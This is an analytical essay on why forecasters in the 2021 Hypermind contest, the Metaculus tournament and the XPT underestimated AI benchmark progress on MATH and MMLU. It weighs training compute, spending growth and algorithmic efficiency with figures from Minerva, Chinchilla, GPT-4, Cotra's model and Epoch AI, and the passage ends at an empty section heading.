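The people who created MATH had already considered how far larger models would get. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, tested GPT-2 at four sizes. The smallest version, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and one fifteen times larger scored 6.9%. That is a gain of about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in size:

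score ≈ 6.9 + 1.3 × log₁₀(parameters ÷ 1.5 billion)

On this trend, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy on MATH. Hendrycks and his co-authors called that impractical and wrote that "scaling is not currently solving MATH". They thought large gains would require new algorithms.

Google made Minerva from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters. The formula gives about 10% for a model of that size, and PaLM itself scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough because the GPT-2 models, unlike PaLM, were specially trained on mathematics problems. Someone who knew PaLM's size in 2021 and trusted the trend would have forecast about 10%, which is further from Minerva's 50.3% than the crowd's forecast of 12.7%.

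The same paper also contained some evidence to the contrary: the right training text could make up for a large difference in model size. Hendrycks and colleagues built a training set of more than five million mathematics exercises. A 0.1-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 5.4%, slightly more than a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but had not been trained on the exercises.

Another of their results would have misled a forecaster about the value of written-out solutions, which were central to Minerva's success a year later. When they had GPT-2 write out a full solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes caused errors in the rest of the solution.

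### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, describe two steps between PaLM and the record. First they trained PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas, which earlier web scrapers had often stripped out. Then they used majority voting, a technique that other researchers had introduced earlier that year. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem and submits the most common final answer. This works because right solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers.

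They did this with PaLM models of three sizes. The two smaller models voted over 256 solutions instead of 64.

| Model | Training compute, GPT-3 = 1 | PaLM | After mathematical text | After voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.15 | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 1.05 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.3 | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The compute column includes the extra mathematical training. It combines the token counts in the Minerva paper with the figures for PaLM and GPT-3 in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). A common approximation is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and that running the model takes 2. The largest Minerva trained on 26 billion extra tokens, and its solutions could be up to 512 tokens long, so

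mathematical training ≈ 6 × 540 billion × 26 billion ≈ 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

voting ≈ 2 × 540 billion × 64 × 512 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per problem, at most

PaLM's original training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The mathematical training added 3.3% to that and raised the MATH score by 24.8 points. Voting raised the score by another 16.7 points. For all 5,000 test problems, it took less than 0.01% as much compute as training PaLM, or about 0.02% if the model processed the question again for every solution.

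The MATH record rose by 43.4 points, from 6.9% to 50.3%. About 96% of that rise came from the two steps that Google added after training PaLM. The differences between the PaLM models suggest that using the extra 3.3% of compute to train on additional general text would have raised the score by less than a tenth of a point.

Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether the gain came from test problems in the new training text. They searched the mathematical web pages for the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved most consistently and found none. They also reworded twenty problems or changed the numbers in them, and accuracy did not clearly drop.

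### Whether Minerva needed PaLM's scale

A defender of the compute explanation can argue, with some support, that these methods worked only because PaLM was so large. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that step-by-step prompting doesn't help until a model reaches a certain size, which fits the poor result with GPT-2. Scale also helped Minerva. With both steps in place, its largest model scored nearly twice as high as its smallest.

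But Minerva could beat the forecast with no more compute than GPT-3 had used in 2020. The 62-billion-parameter version took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scored 43.4%. The smallest version took about a seventh as much and scored 14.1% without any voting, above the forecast of 12.7%.

The 62-billion-parameter model also makes it possible to test an extreme case of compute neglect, in which the forecasters assumed that nobody would ever train a model with more compute than GPT-3. The effect of the compute they left out would then be roughly the difference in score between the 62-billion and 540-billion models, which is 4.4 points with PaLM alone and 6.9 points with the full Minerva method. The forecast was too low by 37.6 points, so knowing the true growth in compute would have closed 12% to 18% of the gap.

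Compute's share is still less than half, at 14% to 38%, when measured in log-odds, which account for the floor and ceiling on percentages.

Voting also uses compute, and researchers disagree about whether to count inference compute alongside training compute. If it does count, voting explains 16.7 of the 37.6 points, or 44%. Adding the difference in scale brings compute's share to 60% in points and about half in log-odds, so compute could then be the main cause. But this requires the forecasters to have expected no growth in training compute. Even then, they would not have learned about voting from better information about chips and budgets, because voting used almost no compute compared with training and was an idea somebody could have tried on GPT-3 in 2020.

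Larger models might have reached 50% eventually without either step. PaLM's score doubled between the 62-billion-parameter version and the 540-billion-parameter version, which used nearly nine times as much compute. If the score had kept doubling with each such increase, reaching 50.3% would have taken about 230 times PaLM's compute. Compute usually grows four- to sixfold a year, so that would have taken three to four years, until 2025 or 2026. The crowd had forecast 52% for June 2025. The match may be a coincidence, since two models are a weak basis for a trend, but it is about what one would expect if forecasters had accounted for larger models and not for the new methods.

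### Whether PaLM's compute was a surprise

PaLM came out just under two years after GPT-3 and used about eight times as much training compute. That is growth of about threefold a year, slower than the trends people knew in 2021.

| Trend | Expected growth between GPT-3 and PaLM |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 estimate, doubling every 3.5 months | About 95× |
| Cotra's 2020 forecast, 5.3-fold a year | About 24× |
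| Long-run growth of four- to sixfold a year | 14× to 31× |
| Actual | 8× |

PaLM's cost wasn't surprising either. At Cotra's 2020 prices, training it would have cost about $25 million, less than a third of the $80 million she had thought someone would likely spend on a training run by the end of 2021.

There is some evidence that the contest forecasters knew about at least one of these trends. Besides the four benchmarks, the contest had two questions about compute, including one about OpenAI's 3.5-month doubling time. Lifland published his forecasts and compared them with the crowd's. He was less confident than the crowd that the doubling time would hold or nearly hold, because he thought companies would soon reach the limit of what they could spend. He also expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd did.

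Lifland expected compute to grow more slowly than the crowd did. He was right, at least going by PaLM, but his forecast for MATH was further off than the crowd's. Even with its higher compute forecast, the crowd predicted a MATH score of only 12.7%. The true compute figure would have given the crowd less reason to expect a high score, so correcting its compute forecast would have made its error on MATH larger.

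This evidence comes from only one forecaster and one crowd. The one that forecast more compute also forecast higher MATH scores, as one would expect if people who foresee more compute also foresee more capability. But the reason Lifland gave for doubting the MATH forecast was that the problems looked extremely hard, not that the models would be too small.

### MMLU and the better use of a budget

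The MMLU forecast was 10.4 points too low. GPT-3 had scored 43.9% in 2020 when given a few example questions. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, above the forecast for June 2022, and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% in March 2022.

Gopher and Chinchilla used almost the same training compute, 5.5 × 10²³ and 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind made Chinchilla a quarter of Gopher's size and trained it on about four times as much text. This better use of compute raised the MMLU score by 7.5 points, which is 72% of the forecast error.

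Training Chinchilla took only 1.8 times as much compute as training GPT-3. A forecaster who applied any of the growth rates above would have expected much more, so knowing the true figure would have lowered her MMLU forecast. Scale does matter on MMLU, where the versions of Gopher and Chinchilla with about 7 billion parameters do no better than guessing. But GPT-3 was already much larger than that, and compute grew little between GPT-3 and Chinchilla.

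### Steinhardt's explanations and the later results

When Steinhardt reviewed the first year, he asked whether the forecasters had been underpaid, unskilled or limited by the website. He didn't suggest that they had underestimated compute or investment. He had been more pessimistic than they were. In 2021, their forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprised him, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. But he had thought about scale, since he had co-written the paper that extrapolated MATH scores from model size.

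In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). He attributes Minerva's success on MATH to step-by-step prompting, more mathematical training data, a larger model, better web scraping and majority voting. He credits the larger model with 7 points and voting with almost 17. For MMLU he suggests "better training, more compute, maybe better pretraining data?" Compute is on both lists, but he doesn't treat it as the main reason on either, and he doesn't mention investment.

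The results for 2023 are better for the compute explanation. The best MATH score that June was 69.6%, against 21% in the 2021 forecast, and it came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with extra mathematical training. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, guessed how the year's gain of about 18 points broke down:

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Training on correct step-by-step solutions | 8 |
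| Larger model | 5 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4 |
| More training data | 2 |
| Less mathematical text than Minerva | −1 |

The larger model and the additional data require more compute, and together they account for 7 of the 18 points, or 39%. These are rough guesses, because OpenAI had published few details of how it trained GPT-4. They also cover only the gain after Minerva, and most of the gap between the 2021 forecast and the 2023 score had opened by June 2022.

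MMLU is the stronger case for compute neglect. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 with no special training for the test. Steinhardt attributed the gain mainly to scaling up and thought he had slightly underestimated how much it would help. In July 2022, after seeing the first results, the Hypermind crowd still expected only 72.5%. Superforecasters in a separate tournament that year also seem to have guessed too low. If the crowd did not foresee a model as large as GPT-4, compute could account for most of its miss.

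However, a good forecast was possible without predicting GPT-4's compute. Steinhardt's median forecast for MMLU was 82%. He noticed that Minerva was better than Chinchilla at science and mathematics questions, so a single model with the strengths of both would already score 74.2%, more than the crowd expected models to score a year later. He then looked at how quickly scores had been rising and allowed for other likely improvements. He considered scaling up, but had no estimate of the next model's training budget. The crowd could have avoided most of its error in the same way.

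MATH scores kept rising after that. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the best score before 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. The 2021 contest forecast for June 2025 was 52%, a level that Minerva had almost reached three years before that date.

Compute neglect was not the main cause of the 2022 misses. On MATH, even assuming no growth in training compute would explain less than half of a forecaster's error, and on MMLU, using the true compute figure would have lowered any forecast based on the known trends. Compute neglect may have been the main cause of the crowd's MMLU miss in 2023, but that depends on how large a model they expected, which the benchmark questions didn't cover.

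## Two tournaments that asked about compute and capability separately

Forecasters in the 2021 contest answered only two questions about compute, so it is hard to tell how their views on compute affected their forecasts for MATH and MMLU. Two larger tournaments asked about both compute and capability. If people underestimate AI because they underestimate compute, the two errors should appear together. Forecasters on the site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated progress on hardware. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) underestimated both capability and compute, and their spending forecasts were so low that this tournament is the strongest evidence for compute neglect.

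### Low on benchmarks, high on hardware

Open Philanthropy commissioned the Metaculus forecasts in 2019, and Metaculus opened the contest to the public with *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020). Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes over three rounds of about 30 questions each. Open Philanthropy also paid Hypermind $121,124 to collaborate on the tournament, which covered hardware, benchmarks, research trends and the economic effects of AI.

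By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of whether the crowd had been biased. For each question, the analyst found the percentile of the crowd's last probability distribution at which the true answer fell. One question was about the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of finding objects in images. The crowd's median was 57.4, almost the same as the existing record, but a new paper raised the record to 58.7, which was at the 97th percentile of the crowd's distribution.

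A single result like this could be bad luck. Over many questions, though, the percentiles of an unbiased forecaster should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch near the top, the forecaster keeps underestimating progress, and if they bunch near the bottom, she keeps overestimating it. (The analyst flipped the scale for measures such as perplexity, where a lower number means faster progress.)

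With all 69 questions pooled, the percentiles were spread about evenly. The pattern changed when the analyst separated them by subject.

| Subject | Example | Crowd's forecasts of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Too low |
| Compute | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chip | Too high |
| Research | Number of new papers in a field of machine learning | Too high |
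| Economy | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but possibly by chance |

The gap between benchmarks and compute was too large to attribute to chance. Their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, and the difference was significant at the 1% level in a regression.

If a Metaculus forecaster had based her benchmark forecasts on her compute forecasts, learning the true compute figures would have led her to reduce her benchmark forecasts, which were already too low. Compute neglect predicts that she would have raised them.

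### The wrong kind of compute

This result is weaker than it looks because some of the compute questions were about the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Scientists mostly use these machines for numerical simulations, and some of the top ones don't contain the graphics chips that AI developers train on. A forecaster could be far too optimistic about the TOP500 and still not know how large the next language model would be.

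The questions about chip prices are more relevant, but the crowd's biggest errors on compute came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Both were temporary, so failing to predict them doesn't show that the crowd overestimated the long-run trend in AI hardware.

The larger gap is in spending, since none of Open Philanthropy's examples of compute questions concerns training budgets. The closest questions are the economic ones. The crowd slightly overestimated measures such as the market value of technology companies, but a company's market value is a poor guide to what it will spend on one training run.

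Metaculus asked about training compute separately in *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), which opened a month after the tournament's announcement. Users forecast the size of the largest training run by several dates. The crowd's median was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days (one petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). Metaculus shows this forecast beside a result of 13,500, which would make it about a quarter too high, but also beside the 321,000 recorded for a different date, which would make it about a nineteenth of the result. Until somebody matches the forecasts to the dates, we can't tell from this question whether the crowd foresaw the growth of training runs.

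The tournament also covered little of the AI boom, because most of its 69 questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after them. The forecasts were not very good in general. About 70% did better than spreading probability evenly over the possible range, and the average score was well below Metaculus's usual standard. The analyst looked at the biggest surprises, which included compute, economic and benchmark questions, and found no common cause.

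The Metaculus results show that a crowd can underestimate benchmark scores while being too optimistic about hardware. This counts against the view that low benchmark forecasts always come from a general failure to expect better computers. The results provide little evidence about people who overlooked training budgets, which the XPT covered directly.

### A $35 million forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some in AI and others in nuclear war, climate change, biosecurity or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. The last forecasts date from 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

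One question was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median superforecaster said $35 million for 2024, with a 90% range of $10 million to $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million.

OpenAI had probably already spent more on a training run than the superforecasters' median when they submitted their forecasts. Hadshar, a researcher who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on the comparison, cites Epoch's estimates that GPT-4 cost $43 million to $50 million to train in 2022. The forecasters couldn't easily have known this, because OpenAI hadn't released the model or its cost. But they were forecasting the largest run more than two years later. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in 2024, cost about $400 million by Epoch's estimate, eleven times the superforecasters' median.

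The longer forecasts were worse. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles only every 8.4 years. That is growth of 9% a year, from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, OpenAI spent that much about 25 years earlier than forecast.

Many participants reached their low numbers by multiplying the cost of current training runs by a modest factor. Their teams argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that status might have driven recent spending. Some expected a shortage of training data to keep language models small. Others thought better algorithms and cheaper chips would offset the growth in model size, so training costs would not rise much.

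The first of these arguments was wrong about both the present and the future. Hadshar cites an Epoch estimate that the cost of the final training run grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022. Two more years of that growth would have taken $10 million to roughly $95 million, so even someone who started from $10 million would have done better by following the long-run trend.

The participants did think about compute. One team described a split between members who applied a modest multiplier to current costs and members who followed Cotra in expecting spending to grow quickly towards the budgets of large technology companies. The low forecasters had heard the case for rapid scaling and rejected it. Discussion did little to improve the forecasts. The experts began with much higher spending forecasts than the superforecasters but lowered them, while the superforecasters raised theirs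 only a little.

In the XPT, the experts moved their AI spending forecasts closer to the other side's and became less accurate. Such a shift was unusual for the tournament. On existential risk, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed either side's forecasts.

### The benchmark results

The same tournament had questions about MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The first forecasts have come due, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

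| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four. But they overestimated climate technology, so they were not sceptical of new technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

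Here, unlike on Metaculus, forecasts of compute and capability were both too low. The group with the higher spending forecast also gave higher probabilities to the benchmark results. Compute neglect would produce this pattern, but comparing two groups is weak evidence. The AI experts may have done better on both just because they followed the field more closely.

In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that any model would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. Google had just reported that its Minerva model scored 50.3%. The superforecasters had evidently not taken that result into account, and they raised their forecasts a great deal in the later stage. This suggests that their first error on MATH came largely from being out of date about what models could already do. They would not have learned about Minerva from a better forecast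 of training budgets.

The superforecasters' miss on MMLU is also hard to attribute to compute, even though they got spending so wrong. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in early 2023, after a training run that cost perhaps $43 million to $50 million. The superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which was not far below that, and by 2024 the same money bought more operations and better algorithms. At Epoch's measured threefold annual gain in efficiency, a developer could have matched GPT-4 two years later for about $5 million. A $35 million run would therefore have been much more than enough to reach GPT-4's score on MMLU.

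A defender could answer that forecasters think in multiples rather than dollars. If they believed that current runs cost $10 million, a $35 million run meant a model only a few times larger than the ones they knew, so they would have expected only a modest improvement. On this view, their important mistake was expecting spending to grow 3.5-fold when it grew about fortyfold. This is a fair reply, but it assumes the forecasters had a rule for turning multiples of spending into benchmark scores. The arguments the institute published for their spending forecasts give no sign of one.

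### What the spending error does to Cotra's model

Cotra's model provides such a rule. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the XPT forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress into it and left the rest of the model unchanged. The result is the probability that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by a given year.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median for transformative AI |
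|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, fastest progress | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, slowest progress | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The biggest reason for the forty-year delay in the median case is slow growth in spending, followed by slowly falling chip prices. The superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5 years.

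Cotra forecast that a developer would spend $100 billion on a training run in 2040. The superforecasters' growth rate gives about $130 million, some 760 times less. Their forecast for chips gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar that year, only two and a half times less than hers. Measured in doublings, spending accounts for 88% of the difference in training compute.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress. They expected the compute needed to match AlexNet on image classification to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra used a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years for transformative AI. Faster algorithmic progress brings the forecast date forward, so the whole forty-year delay comes from the superforecasters' views on compute. The two halving times are only roughly comparable because the superforecasters' figure is for one narrow task. But when the institute lengthened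 that figure to 2.7 years to allow for this, the results barely changed.

The replacement test requires actual figures rather than Cotra's inputs, so the table below uses the growth rates from the earlier comparison with her forecast.

| Growth per year | Superforecasters | Actual | Error in doublings | Share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.09× | 2.5× | 1.20 | 49% |
| Operations per dollar and run length | 1.18× | 1.44× | 0.28 | 12% |
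| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.54× | 3.0× | 0.96 | 39% |
| Effective compute | 2.0× | 10.8× | 2.44 | 100% |

Compute accounts for 61% of the error, so it is the main cause here, unlike in Cotra's case. It would account for all of the error under the more generous assumption that growth in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress.

The superforecasters' growth rates run to 2050, and nobody should expect budgets to keep growing 2.5-fold a year for that long. But their near-term forecasts were not much better. Their median for 2030 was about $100 million, which implies growth of 19% a year from 2024. With that growth rate, compute's share is still 58%. It rises to 68% if we take actual algorithmic progress from Epoch's rate for image classification, the task in the question, instead of the rate for language models.

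Compute neglect would be the right diagnosis for anyone who reasoned as Cotra did and used these numbers as inputs. The forty-year delay to her forecast assumes her original compute requirement, and a different requirement would change it. If the true requirement is low enough, developers can afford it soon even on the budgets the superforecasters predicted, and the error about spending would delay the forecast by only a few years.

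### The pessimism that compute doesn't explain

The superforecasters reasoned differently from Cotra. With their inputs, her model gives about a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. But when the institute asked them directly in a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%.

Hadshar ran the same exercise with Epoch's Direct Approach, a 2023 model that resembles Cotra's but derives the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. Epoch's default inputs continue past trends in spending and algorithms.

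| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| The group's own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Slow growth in spending was again the largest cause of the delay, with slow algorithmic progress a close second. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, whose estimate was far too low, but slower progress than Epoch's more recent figures indicate.

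These numbers give a rough measure of how much of the superforecasters' pessimism came from their inputs. The fall from 76% to 53% reduces the odds from about 3.2 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, a factor of 2.8. The further fall to 3.75%, or odds of about 1 to 26, is a factor of 29. On a log scale, the inputs account for 23% of the total gap for the superforecasters and 19% for the experts.

The replacement test supports the same conclusion more directly. If the superforecasters had accepted Epoch's figures for spending and algorithms, and their odds had risen by the same factor of 2.8 as the model's, their probability of transformative AI by 2070 would have gone from 3.75% to about 10%. Even that increase would come partly from the algorithm figures.

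Some of the remaining gap comes from the survey's definition of transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. A forecaster could expect AI to match human workers and still doubt that growth would ever be that fast, because of regulation, scarce materials or slow adoption. The superforecasters gave a higher figure, 13%, for AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a comparable degree. But that is still far below the 35% and 53% from the two models. With the 13% figure, the inputs explain only about a third of the gap in the Direct Approach.

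The survey answers were also inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100, although the second has to be at least as likely as the first. Around 26% of them put the chance of human-level AI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The exact size of the gap therefore deserves little weight, but correcting for inconsistencies of this size would not bring 3.75% close to 35%.

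It is too early to call the 3.75% a miss, since 2070 is decades away. But the gap shows that the superforecasters' expectations for AI did not follow from their expectations for compute, at least not in the way that Cotra's or Epoch's model would connect them. The institute thought the superforecasters were unlikely to have accepted either model's assumptions. They doubted that a given amount of compute would have such large effects, and knowing the true size of future training runs would not have removed that doubt.

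Doubts about AI's usefulness may also have lowered the spending forecasts. A forecaster who thinks AI will be of limited use has good reason to expect limited spending, because companies won't pay billions for a product that earns little. Some XPT teams argued that spending would rise as AI created more value. If the superforecasters also linked spending to value, their $35 million forecast was partly a result of their pessimism about AI, and correcting that figure alone would have left the pessimism in place.

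### A check that nobody seems to have published

The XPT data could separate these explanations, because the same people forecast both spending and benchmarks. Researchers could check whether participants who expected larger training runs also expected higher scores on MATH and MMLU, but nobody appears to have published that analysis. The institute's summary of its accuracy results reports correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on existential risk, but it does not compare accuracy with spending forecasts.

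If participants who forecast high spending predicted benchmark results no more accurately than the others, that would be strong evidence against compute neglect as an explanation for this tournament's misses.

A positive relationship would be harder to interpret. People who are enthusiastic about AI may forecast high numbers for everything, and people who read the latest papers may know both what training runs cost and what models can do. A better check would use participants' revisions between the first and last stages. If those who raised their spending forecasts after discussion also raised their benchmark forecasts, and equally well-informed teammates who kept their spending forecasts the same did not raise theirs, that would be good evidence that one belief drove the other.

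The AI experts' median forecast for the best MATH score by the end of 2024 was 80%, about 15 points below the actual record of 94.8%. Their $60 million spending forecast was about 2.7 doublings below the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. Even if experts who expected more spending also expected higher scores, the spending error would explain more than half of the MATH miss only if each doubling of expected spending came with an expected score at least 2.7 points higher.

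The sample would be small, since only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each of the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs. With 32 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the check could easily miss a weak link between compute and capability forecasts. A link strong enough to make compute the main cause would be easier to find.

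## How much progress came from algorithms, data and training methods

The comparisons with Cotra, Davidson and the superforecasters all assumed that algorithmic efficiency actually grew about threefold a year. Under that assumption, and with Alexander's growth rates, compute accounts for 23% of Cotra and Davidson's error. That share would fall to 14% if efficiency grew sixfold a year, and compute would become the main cause if efficiency grew less than 1.7-fold. Most estimates are well above 1.7, but they are rough, and some of the gains credited to better algorithms may be a by-product of using more compute.

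### Comparing old models with new ones

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they compare models of different dates and sizes. Anson Ho and colleagues did this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They looked at how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and one other standard collection. Their starting point was a scaling law in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D grow:

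L = A/N^α + B/D^β

They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, so that after t years N and D act like

N × e^(g·t) and D × e^(h·t)

A statistical fit finds the values of g and h that best match the models' actual losses. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at the rate g + h.

The 95% confidence interval for their eight-month halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to yearly gains of 6.4-fold to 1.8-fold. Ho later gave a much wider interval for the yearly gain, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, in Epoch AI's review of all the estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

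Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in text prediction between compute and algorithms. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the gain, depending on which models they compared. Algorithms accounted for 19% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, but only 7% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3, probably because developers were enlarging their models so quickly in those years.

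Algorithms account for a larger share of progress when the share is calculated from growth rates over the whole period. By the same paper's estimates, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023 while physical compute rose about a millionfold, so algorithms supplied 42% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, since no comparison in the dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

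### One scale for many benchmarks

How well a model predicts Wikipedia text is a poor guide to what it can do, and most benchmarks stop being informative after a year or two, when every good model scores near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and a different group of colleagues, addresses these problems by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale, much as chess sites rate both players and puzzles. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's regularly updated measure of model capability, uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

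The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho's team fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models don't all have to take the same tests, provided the tests overlap enough to link them.

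Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. This puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, for which the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. A single number inevitably leaves out some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, tend to do better than the scale predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

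Neither dates nor compute go into the fit, which leaves researchers free to study both afterwards. To estimate efficiency, Ho's team assumed

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Models in one family share methods and data, so comparing the small ones with the large ones gives k. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. With k in hand, a model's capability and compute give its b. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6, hence the sixfold yearly gain.

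Overall frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, so better methods and data account for about 54% of that rise. Compute would have to grow 4.5-fold a year to account for the rest, which is consistent with Epoch's separate measurement of four- to fivefold growth.

The sixfold figure is based on twelve Llama models. The first two generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The confidence intervals range from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho's team distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimate would be between fourfold and fivefold.

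In the later review, Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table converts the main estimates into algorithms' share of a year's growth in effective compute, counting better data as part of algorithms.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Share if compute grows 4× | Share if compute grows 5× |
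|---|---|---|
| 1.5×, low end of Ho's wider interval | 23% | 20% |
| 3×, language models to 2023 | 44% | 41% |
| 6×, Rosetta Stone | 56% | 53% |
| 10×, Epoch's best guess | 62% | 59% |

Compute and algorithms have therefore mattered about equally, and neither is small enough for a forecaster to leave out.

### Catching up with an existing model

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates. It measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the median rate of decline across these levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

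Critics objected that this result comes largely from two models, the largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any reasonably efficient successor looks like a breakthrough by comparison. Removing both models lowers the average from 57-fold to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold, so the objection is only partly right.

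The spread between the lines is a bigger problem. Epoch AI points out that one capability level gives a gain of 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. Older work on image classifiers had a similar weakness. In Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, the estimated rate varies about tenfold depending on whether the researcher picks an easy or a hard target.

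The forecasts in question are about when a capability first appears, so even an accurate catch-up rate would be the wrong number to use. Followers know that the goal is reachable, and they can train on the leader's output, which researchers call distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of a larger model called BERT with 3% of the training compute, but it didn't surpass BERT.

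### Labs choose how much compute to use

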